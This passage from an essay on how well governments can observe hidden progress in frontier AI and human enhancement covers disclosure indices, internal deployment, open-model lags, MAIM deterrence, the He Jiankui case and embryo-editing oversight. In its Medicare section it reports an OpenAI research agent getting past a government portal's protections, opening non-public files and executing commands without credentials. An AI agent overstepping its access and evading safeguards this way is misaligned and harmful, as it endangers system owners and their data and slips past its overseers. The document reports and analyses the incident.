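Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclose how much compute they used for their final training run. Neither is a leading AI developer, and IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million. Wan and colleagues observe that companies disclose least about the models that probably used the most compute, based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A government that relied on these disclosures would therefore learn most about the companies that were least worrying. Developers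 that release their models' weights disclose more on average, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half of its ranking.

Companies are more willing to publish test results, which help to sell their products, and 12 of the 13 do. But only AI21 Labs and IBM provide the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. None reveals how much the test questions overlap with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

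None of the 100 indicators asks what a company's unreleased models can do.

### Models in use before release

When a company releases a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can't do this when a model is deployed only internally, so they learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The same model may also be able to do more inside the company. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions that refuse no requests, and they can let a model read the company's private code or start training runs.

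Companies do not routinely say when they began using a model, so the evidence on delays before release comes from individual cases. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their developers also appear to have used before release, but gives no dates.

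The best-documented recent case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos widely "during the later stages of its development". Anthropic also reported that the model had made its employees about four times as productive on average. It published detailed test results before releasing the model, so outsiders knew roughly what Mythos could do, but only after Anthropic had begun to benefit from using the model.

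These cases are compatible with Kokotajlo's guess that a frontier capability exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, but they are too few to test it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, gives a rough measure of how much such a delay matters. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, someone who saw each model six months late would be about seven points behind, which is nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

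A company may delay releasing a model for reasons other than secrecy. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and a rule that forced companies to release models sooner would leave less time for this. But some models may never be released. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with a model that could carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. One thought a company would use the large model to train cheaper ones and sell only those. Outsiders would then know that a better model existed, but not how much better it was.

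A company can also release a model to only a few customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. The public knows that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, but independent researchers without access cannot check what else it can do.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish the test scores of their internal models at least every 90 days, and to say what share of their internal computing goes to those models. They admit that a sudden rise in this share could alarm competitors and make them hurry, and would give the most sensitive figures only to regulators or other trusted outsiders. A company may also be unable to report what its own models can do because it has not found out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether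 companies test internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that the agent got past the portal's protections and opened non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that it had seen any individual's records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all, and that it had found a way to make the server run instructions without an account or password.

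The Australian government heard about this on 10 September, when OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it told the government unacceptable. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about the first eight weeks of the 84 days between it and the email. In mid-August, it discovered what the agent had done while reviewing old training and test records because of the attack on Hugging Face. If it had told Australia that same day, the government would still have learned two months late. Services Australia, which ran the portal, apparently had not noticed the breach either. Officials read the email the day after it arrived, told the country's cyber-security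 agency on 15 September and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show these delays in Canberra.

The breach is useful evidence about the second assumption behind openness, although it was a single incident, not a research programme's progress, and Australia is not OpenAI's rival. Other governments would want to know that an agent can break into a government server. But OpenAI did not know about this case for eight weeks, so it could not have told them during that time even if it had published everything it knew.

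### How far behind the open models are

Outsiders disagree even about models that anyone can test. Much of the argument is about how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so Americans often treat that gap as an estimate of how far China trails the United States.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at 8 points on its index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The company's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag for hacking and other cyber skills. Mozilla, which supports open software, made its own calculation for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

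| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend partly on how the lag is measured. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes looking back, to find when closed models were as good as today's best open model, from looking forward, to predict when open models will match today's best closed model. Only the first can be answered so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each generation, and finds that this time has halved with every generation. Epoch's general figures show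 no such fall. Both could be right, because open developers may copy each breakthrough faster while closed developers move on to the next.

A lag in months can also give a different impression from a gap in points. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should take almost seven months to close, yet Epoch measures a lag of four months, possibly because progress comes in jumps. For example, a closed company might release a model on 1 January that scores ten points above the old record. If the best open model on 1 May scores two points above the old record, it is eight points behind but only four months late, because no model was that good before January.

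Mozilla's figure comes from METR's data on time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that the horizon of closed models was 1.74 times that of open ones and was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, the lag would be only 71 days, or a little over two months.

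All these estimates compare released models. Epoch AI says its own estimate probably understates the real gap, because closed companies do not always release their best models. If closed companies held models back for six months and open developers held theirs back for one, a published lag of four months would mean a real lag of nine.

### Tests that models outgrow

Time horizons are also hard to measure for the most capable models. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks do not give reliable results above 16 hours. Its estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which sets no upper limit. Measuring a model's horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and very long tasks are expensive to create because someone has to pay skilled people to do them first.

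Forecasts differ widely beyond that point. In METR's data, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. The best model a year later will manage tasks of about 200 hours if horizons double every 89 days, but only about 54 hours if they double every 5.5 months. A government would want to know which rate is right, but it could not find out from METR's present tasks.

Academic papers are not much help in following the frontier, partly because researchers often test cheaper models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined about 4,000 papers in which the tested model had a more capable sibling from the same company, such as papers that tested GPT-4o mini rather than GPT-4o. It found a median difference of 12.63 points on Epoch's index between the two siblings, which is more than the average gap between open and closed models and equals almost eleven months of progress at the frontier.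 A few pairs of models account for most of these papers, and the figure does not apply to papers that tested the best model available. But an official who read the literature without checking the model names could easily conclude that AI was about a year less advanced than it was.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of outsiders failing to understand information they could have read. When the Chinese company released the model in January 2025, investors sold American technology shares, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", and that many leading AI developers were surprised too.

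DeepSeek's progress had been visible from outside. It had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published a technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. According to that report, V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Outsiders could make this estimate for V3 but not for OpenAI's o1.

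Many commentators who did read the report took its figure of $5.6 million for the cost of the whole project. The report said that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Some people therefore went from ignoring DeepSeek to underestimating its costs.

Publishing R1 shortened the surprise but did not prevent it. Within weeks, researchers elsewhere had reproduced parts of the method and tested the model themselves. If DeepSeek had kept R1 for internal use, American officials might have continued to underestimate it for much longer.

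### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments that doubt what their rivals publish can spy on them instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that relies on such spying. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, and they expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others. In their view, any major power would sabotage a rival's project before that happened, and a state that knows this has less reason to rush to build superintelligence. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

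The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that deters nuclear war by threatening retaliation. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival succeeds rather than in retaliation. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. A state that detected one would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want companies to build data centres far from cities so that such strikes would not kill civilians. They also want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, and to accept inspections so that no state has to rely on spying alone.

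Jason Ross Arnold, in the AI Frontiers article, objects that neither the United States nor China can see the other's progress well enough for this to work. If American agencies saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, they might mistake it for a dash and attack. They might also overlook a new type of model that did put China ahead. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but DeepSeek advanced through better algorithms. Intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough could come faster than they can report it. Spying can also make matters worse, because a spy who can tell how far a rival has got may be able to steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false evidence that it is behind.

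High stakes make these problems worse. Suppose a government believes that domination by a rival would be twenty times as bad as the consequences of attacking. On average, it would then do better to attack whenever it thought the rival's dash for superintelligence had more than a 5 per cent chance of success. If it attacked on evidence that barely met this threshold, it would be mistaken 19 times out of 20. The more a government fears superintelligence, the weaker the evidence on which it will act, so MAIM needs the most accurate intelligence when both sides have the most reason to hide what they are doing.

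### Whether anyone can watch the red line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes a related objection. Deterrence works only if a state can't reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and others can see it cross. A recursion is a poor line because by the time a rival's AI systems are doing all its research, there may be very little time left to respond.

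States could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's statement that AI wrote about 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements, though people still set its research priorities. OpenAI therefore publicly intends to approach something like MAIM's red line. But a foreign government would struggle to say exactly when OpenAI had crossed it, and OpenAI might too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after training by giving it better tools.

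MIRI also finds the plan circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres, which are much easier to see. But this would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to keep.

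Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM could still make visibility worse, because a state that expects its rivals to sabotage any advanced project they find has a new reason to hide its work. They answer that hiding and fortifying a project takes time and money, and that a state which refuses all transparency confirms its hostile intentions. This would be convincing if a country moved its data centres into bunkers. Ordinary secrecy is harder to interpret, since OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose almost nothing about their computing power, probably for commercial reasons.

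They also think there will be time to react, because in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. The usable part of that time depends on how soon outsiders find out. If a recursion takes six months and foreign agencies need four to become confident it is happening, their governments have two months to choose and carry out a response. Kokotajlo expects companies to be especially secretive at this stage, which would shorten the time further.

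On red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But Americans would know at once if their power failed, whereas a recursion would take place inside another country's buildings, and its rivals might not know about it. An imprecise threat can deter an act that everyone will notice, but it is much less useful against people who expect to go undetected.

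The best answer MAIM's proponents have to the charge of circularity is that spying already works. Frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and security at most laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can get information from them. Deterrence could therefore begin with espionage and lead to agreed inspections later. This may well describe the present situation, but it depends on the laboratories staying insecure. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to protect their models from thieves, and if they succeed, they will also make it harder for China to see how far they have got. Under MAIM, that could make China more likely to attack.

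### What open developers reveal about closed ones

Published research gives a minimum estimate of what a closed developer can do. Once DeepSeek had explained how it built R1, governments could assume that any competent company with as many chips could build something similar. A state could make the same estimate of a rival's secret laboratory without spying on it. Kantrowitz saw this use for cheap unclassified research programmes.

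Open research doesn't show the maximum progress a rival could have made. R1 was evidence that a secret laboratory might be at least as far along, but it didn't show whether that laboratory was a month or a year ahead. The maximum usually matters more than the minimum to someone deciding whether to hurry or to attack, because they fear a rival who is much further along than anyone thinks. Open research also leaves out part of the method. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included full information about the training data. Outsiders can measure what such a model does today, but they have less information for predicting what its developer's next model will do.

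The two leading countries also learn about each other in different ways. Arnold observes that Chinese companies increasingly release open models, which American analysts can study freely, while Chinese spies probably find it easier to get into American laboratories than American spies do to get into Chinese ones. Either side could lose its main source of information through a decision unrelated to the race. A Chinese company might stop releasing its models to protect its profits, and an American one might improve its security to keep out criminals.

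When a lab stops reporting something it used to disclose, the change could be informative, as the silence of American physicists was to Flerov. If DeepSeek stopped reporting what hardware it uses, analysts would have a reason to ask why. OpenAI already doesn't report its hardware, so its continued silence wouldn't give them the same reason.

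## Detecting enhancement research

A laboratory that edits human embryos is much harder to find than one that trains a large AI model. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that studies how to correct disease-causing genes in embryos. Its tank looks like a giant thermos and holds up to 40 embryos. Fertility clinics own similar tanks, incubators and microscopes, so neither satellite images nor electricity records would single out a clinic that had begun editing. The work may also become cheap. According to KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, the founder of the embryo-editing company Preventive thinks editing could one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

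Other kinds of enhancement leave different evidence:

| Method | What a monitor could see | When effects appear | Who could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Registered trials, bulk purchases, traces in blood or urine | Within hours | Anyone with a supply, including an army |
| Stimulation through the scalp | Sales of equipment that hospitals and hobbyists also buy | Within minutes or weeks | Almost any laboratory |
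| Brain implants | Surgical teams, and devices that show up on a scan | Months after surgery | A state with its own hospitals |
| Embryo selection | Clinic records and orders for genetic tests | About 20 years after birth | Any clinic that already tests embryos for disease |
| Embryo editing | Laboratory records, and DNA that the child did not inherit | About 20 years after birth | A small clinic with a skilled embryologist |

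Drugs and stimulation devices that work quickly have had small effects so far. Genetic methods might eventually have larger effects, but only when the resulting children grow up.

Editing can leave a trace in a child's DNA, but selection leaves none because every gene comes from a parent. People are born with roughly 70 small mutations that neither parent carries, scattered at random among billions of positions. An inspector who compared a child's DNA with both parents' and found several new changes at exactly the places linked to better memory could be fairly sure that they were edited in. But the inspector would need a reason to suspect that family, and the child would already have been born.

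Patents are the nearest equivalent in embryo editing to advanced AI chips, though nothing in the field is as scarce as those chips. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base and prime editing, two newer techniques that rewrite DNA without cutting through both strands. Undark (2026) reports that the institute's written licences prohibit any use on the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos, whose changes pass to later generations). A company that hopes to sell a treatment has to take that prohibition seriously, but a secret government laboratory does not.

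### The He Jiankui case

In 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, produced the first children born from edited embryos. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructs how he did it. In March 2017, He Jiankui submitted his plan to the ethics committee of a Shenzhen hospital, and seven people apparently signed their approval. He then recruited couples in which the husband had HIV through a Beijing AIDS group, and eight couples enrolled.

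He Jiankui wanted to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable the gene CCR5. The gene makes a protein through which HIV enters immune cells. The fathers had HIV, but the clinic would wash the virus from their sperm, so they were not going to infect their children. The edit was meant to give healthy embryos a lifelong resistance to HIV that most people lack, which makes it closer to enhancement than to treatment. Disabling CCR5 also improves memory in mice, but nobody has shown the same in healthy people, and He Jiankui rejected enhancing intelligence as a goal.

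The first attempt at a pregnancy failed. By April 2018 another woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to twin girls that October. According to He Jiankui's own data, one twin had the edit in both copies of the gene, but the other did not and would not be protected from HIV.

In 2003, China's health ministry issued guidelines that prohibited clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy but set no criminal penalty. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, and relied on national governments and voluntary self-regulation to apply them. He Jiankui later told an astonished bioethicist that he had complied with all the criteria. The hospital said that its ethics committee had never met to discuss the project and that the signatures were probably forged. Nobody outside the project had checked the signatures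 while it was under way.

Ryan Ferrell, who handled publicity for He Jiankui, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent at least half an hour explaining why the experiment was wrong and assumed he had prevented it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned that it endangered the child, but asked not to be "kept in the loop". Stephen Quake, in whose laboratory He Jiankui had once worked, said he had advised against the experiment, yet congratulated him on the pregnancy. A business consultant looked for investors. Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor, sat in on a meeting where couples gave their consent. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams also reports a later allegation that Deem regularly received data about the participants, which Deem denies.

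None of the 60 is known to have alerted a regulator or the public before the births. If each had independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one warning would have been 95 per cent. Their decisions were not independent, and some people only had suspicions or heard very late, but the silence is still striking because most of them had little to fear. Soviet scientists who kept quiet about biological weapons would have risked severe punishment by speaking out, whereas an American professor could have telephoned a journalist. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, notes that some said they had kept quiet because they were unsure of He Jiankui's intentions. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, thought he could restrain He Jiankui by building a relationship with him. It was also unclear whom a foreign scientist should tell, so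 Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, proposed an international channel for such reports.

The experiment became public because He Jiankui had described it in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials. Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, found the entry and published the story on 26 November 2018. The twins had already been born, and He Jiankui had planned to announce their births a month or two after a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong that week, so the discovery brought the news forward only slightly. It also depended on his wanting recognition, and a state secretly enhancing its future scientists would not register the trial.

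Two days later, He Jiankui told the summit that another woman was pregnant. China's science ministry suspended his work as unlawful, according to Science News, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

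These penalties may deter other scientists, but they do little to help anyone detect those who go ahead. The Harvard geneticist George Church doubts that detection was the problem, since China has excellent surveillance and He Jiankui was not very secretive. Church offers no direct evidence that the central government knew, but a text message suggests that He Jiankui had discussed the timing of the announcement with a local official. If officials did know, a better registry would not have stopped the experiment, because those with the power to act already had the information.

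### Registries and confidential reports

After the scandal, the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed an expert committee, which reported in July 2021. According to the National Academies' *WHO Panel Recommends Global Standards for Oversight and Governance* (2021), the committee called for an international registry of genome-editing experiments, a confidential way to report illegal or unethical research, and a WHO policy that genome-editing research should take place only in countries with rules and oversight. WHO's science division was to review progress within three years.

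Under the plan summarised in The Conversation's *WHO guidelines on human genome editing*, an ethics committee would approve each clinical trial before it entered the registry. But an official who looked only at the documents might have found nothing wrong with He Jiankui's trial, which was listed in a genuine registry and had an approval in its paperwork. NewsX's *UN demands a global database of human gene editing research* quotes the WHO committee's warning that unscrupulous stem-cell clinics had registered procedures to make them look like properly sanctioned trials. Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) reports that the committee also accepted that making all studies public would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists.

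A registry is more useful for exposing work that is missing from it. If every lawful trial has an entry, a nurse or supplier who comes across an unlisted one has reason to be suspicious. Confidential reporting then gives that person a way to report it, which addresses the silence of the 60 more directly than any database. A government would still have to be willing to investigate, because WHO cannot force a clinic to let it in.

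Publication doesn't guarantee disclosure either. In March 2025 a child died a week after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a rare brain disorder at a Shanghai hospital. The researchers published their study in *Nature* eleven months later without mentioning the death. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* says that investigators also found an undisclosed animal safety report, and that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the treatment without the extra evidence it had asked for. According to Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death*, *Science* and Retraction Watch revealed the death in late July 2026, sixteen months after it happened. The case involved treatment rather than enhancement, but it shows that a hospital can know about a death within days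 while people who follow the field through its journals do not.

### The proposed ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing, meaning the use of edited embryos, eggs or sperm to produce children. On behalf of all three, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cited too little evidence of safety, few patients who would need it given the progress of other therapies, and no ethical consensus. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), responding to new commercial ventures and asking for "enforceable global governance".

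BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force and can only guide national legislatures. The call also doesn't cover embryo selection, which changes no genes, so a country could fully observe the moratorium while its clinics chose embryos for intelligence.

The claim that few patients need embryo editing is well supported. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. Other couples at risk can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Because the medical market is so small, critics suspect that companies are really interested in enhancement. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, made a similar point at a conference in California with a slide that read "Germline Genetic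 Modification is Only for Enhancement".

An inspector could struggle to tell whether a laboratory is correcting a disease gene or altering a gene for a desirable trait, because both involve the same equipment and nearly the same steps. Intelligence, however, depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. A laboratory that edited embryos for intelligence would have to make many changes to achieve much, and those would be easier to recognise in a child's DNA than one corrected mutation.

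### Where the companies work and what they disclose

American law indirectly blocks pregnancies from edited embryos. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its spending bills that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving edited embryos. Companies may still experiment on embryos in the laboratory. A separate clause denies federal money to research on human embryos, so the government does not receive the grant applications and progress reports it uses to follow other medical research.

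Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from journalists and from the companies' own statements:

| Company | Stated purpose | Location | Disclosure and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Preventing hereditary disease | San Francisco, with possible work in the United Arab Emirates | By November 2025, had named neither its target diseases nor its techniques |
| Origin Genomics | Correcting severe inherited disease | New York | Showed reporters its laboratory but asked them to withhold the address |
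| Bootstrap Bio | Preventing disease, with intelligence as part of its pitch | California, with possible trials on adults in Próspera, Honduras | Closed in late 2025 |
| Nucleus Genomics | Screening embryos for disease and traits | United States | Sells its tests openly |

In *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, Wall Street Journal reporters Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) describe Preventive's work as a "secretive project" to produce an edited baby and name Sam Altman, his husband and the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong as backers. They also report that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple who were interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe. Neither version has been independently confirmed. In *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, Palmgren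 (2025) found that Preventive and another new company, Manhattan Genomics, had not disclosed which diseases or techniques they were working on.

Manhattan Genomics closed soon afterwards, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States under an independent review board. Its competitors offer less, although a board that approves research does not carry out unannounced inspections.

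Companies that want to go further can work abroad. Berry suggested that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations behind the moratorium think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. "Three-parent" IVF, which combines the parents' DNA with mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy) from a donor's egg, is a precedent. The New York doctor John Zhang carried out the procedure in Mexico because he could not do so at home, and the public learned of the resulting baby from *New Scientist* in 2016. A few clinics around the world now sell the treatment, according to an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society.

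Patients can easily get around laws on embryo screening without moving an embryo. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients, whose clinics are not allowed to select embryos for intelligence, had requested the raw genetic data from their tests and sent it to an American company to have the embryos ranked. A regulator inspecting the clinic would have seen only a lawful test.

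### What embryo selection can achieve

Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that differences between embryos from the same parents would produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points in the children's scores, and that a genetic test could predict this variation perfectly. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) compared with choosing at random.

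The figure of 7.5 follows if simple inherited effects account for half of the variation in IQ, because half of that half occurs between siblings: 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5. A real test predicts much less. If it explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, the gain becomes roughly 1.54 × 15 × √(*R*²/2):

| Number of embryos | Perfect test (*R*² = 50%) | *R*² = 10% | *R*² = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
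| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |

Even these lower figures are optimistic. Tests predict less well between siblings than between strangers, because part of what they detect in the general population is the effect of family environment, which siblings share. Many IVF patients also have far fewer than ten healthy embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors of the time. Shai Carmi, a geneticist who worked on that study, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that parents might gain three or four.

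Companies claim larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics had told prospective customers that choosing among ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula above, a gain that large requires a test that explains about 13.5 per cent of the variation between siblings. Nobody can check such a claim directly yet, because the selected children are too young.

A rival government could not detect gains of this size in national test results. IVF accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, or about 96,000. If all those children gained four points, the average for everyone born that year would rise by a tenth of a point. Assuming that IVF children would otherwise have typical scores, the number scoring above 145 would rise from about 5,000 to 5,200, or to 6,100 with the full gain of 11.5 points. These differences would appear only after the children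 had spent years at school.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a technique not yet possible in humans, in which scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into new eggs and sperm and repeat the selection. They thought five rounds might gain up to 65 points. All the rounds would take place in laboratory dishes, so a state could complete several before there was a child for anyone to notice.

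In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expects many countries to object to genetic selection at first, and some to change their minds once others have adopted it. A country that refused would risk becoming a "cognitive backwater" and losing economic, scientific and military contests. The pressure would build slowly, since the first selected children would need about 20 years to start work. But a rival would have to learn of the programme early to keep up. If it found out after ten years and copied the programme at once, its own selected adults would start work ten years after the first country's. Fear of that delay could push a government to act on rumours.

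### Claims about enhanced soldiers

In December 2020, John Ratcliffe, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had run tests on members of its army in the hope of developing soldiers with "biologically enhanced capabilities". He did not say what the tests were, how many soldiers took part or whether they had worked. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

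Even if Ratcliffe's claim is true, it covers a very wide range of activities. Giving tired pilots modafinil is a biological attempt to improve their performance, and the US Air Force has approved the drug for some of its crews. Editing embryos would also qualify, but it could not produce a soldier for at least 18 years. Public sources suggest interest more than achievement. In 2019, the analysts Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick documented Chinese military writing on biotechnology and signs that military researchers were exploring CRISPR, but they described its use to make better soldiers as hypothetical.

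A year after Ratcliffe's article, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. It said they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The restriction does not establish what the academy has built, because the department published no evidence that such a weapon existed, and "purported" suggests it was not sure. "Brain control" could mean different things, from disrupting an enemy's thinking to letting a soldier steer a drone with an implant.

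China could make similar accusations using only public documents. In 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to develop non-surgical brain–machine interfaces for able-bodied service members. Because the programme is public, other governments can see its aim and contractors, but not whether a secret programme has gone further.

The day after Ratcliffe's article appeared, the French armed forces ministry published its defence ethics committee's opinion on the "augmented soldier". The committee allowed research, including on implants, to continue, mainly because France might otherwise fall behind armies with fewer scruples. It also wanted scientists to study each method's risks and side effects before commanders had to decide whether to use it. It ruled out genetic enhancement and anything that would take away a soldier's free will or make it hard to return to civilian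 life.

The French committee considered the possibility that a rival had enhanced its troops enough to justify research, even without proof. A Chinese committee could use the French opinion to reach the same conclusion. It would be hard to calm that fear through inspections, because inspectors would have to show that no military hospital in a large country was running a small trial.

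## Disclosure to inspectors instead of to everyone

Confidential disclosure is meant to inform governments but not rivals. The developer tells a trusted party what systems it has, what they can do and how safe they are, but not how it made them. A government could then learn that a company was close to automating its own research without any competitor learning how to do the same.

This division is hard to maintain, because judging a system's safety often requires knowing how it was made. To find out whether training taught a model to deceive its developers, for example, an evaluator has to look at the training data and at what the training rewarded. A competitor would very much like to see both. The main arrangements differ in how much they reveal and in whether anyone can insist on them:

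| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who can compel it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers see unreleased models and internal records | Nobody yet | The company narrows the access or the subject |
| Reports required by law | Officials receive incident reports and summaries of risks | The EU, some American states | The company has not noticed the problem, or the law does not cover it |
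| Independent audits | An auditor checks the company's claims | Mostly nobody | The auditor depends on the company for income |
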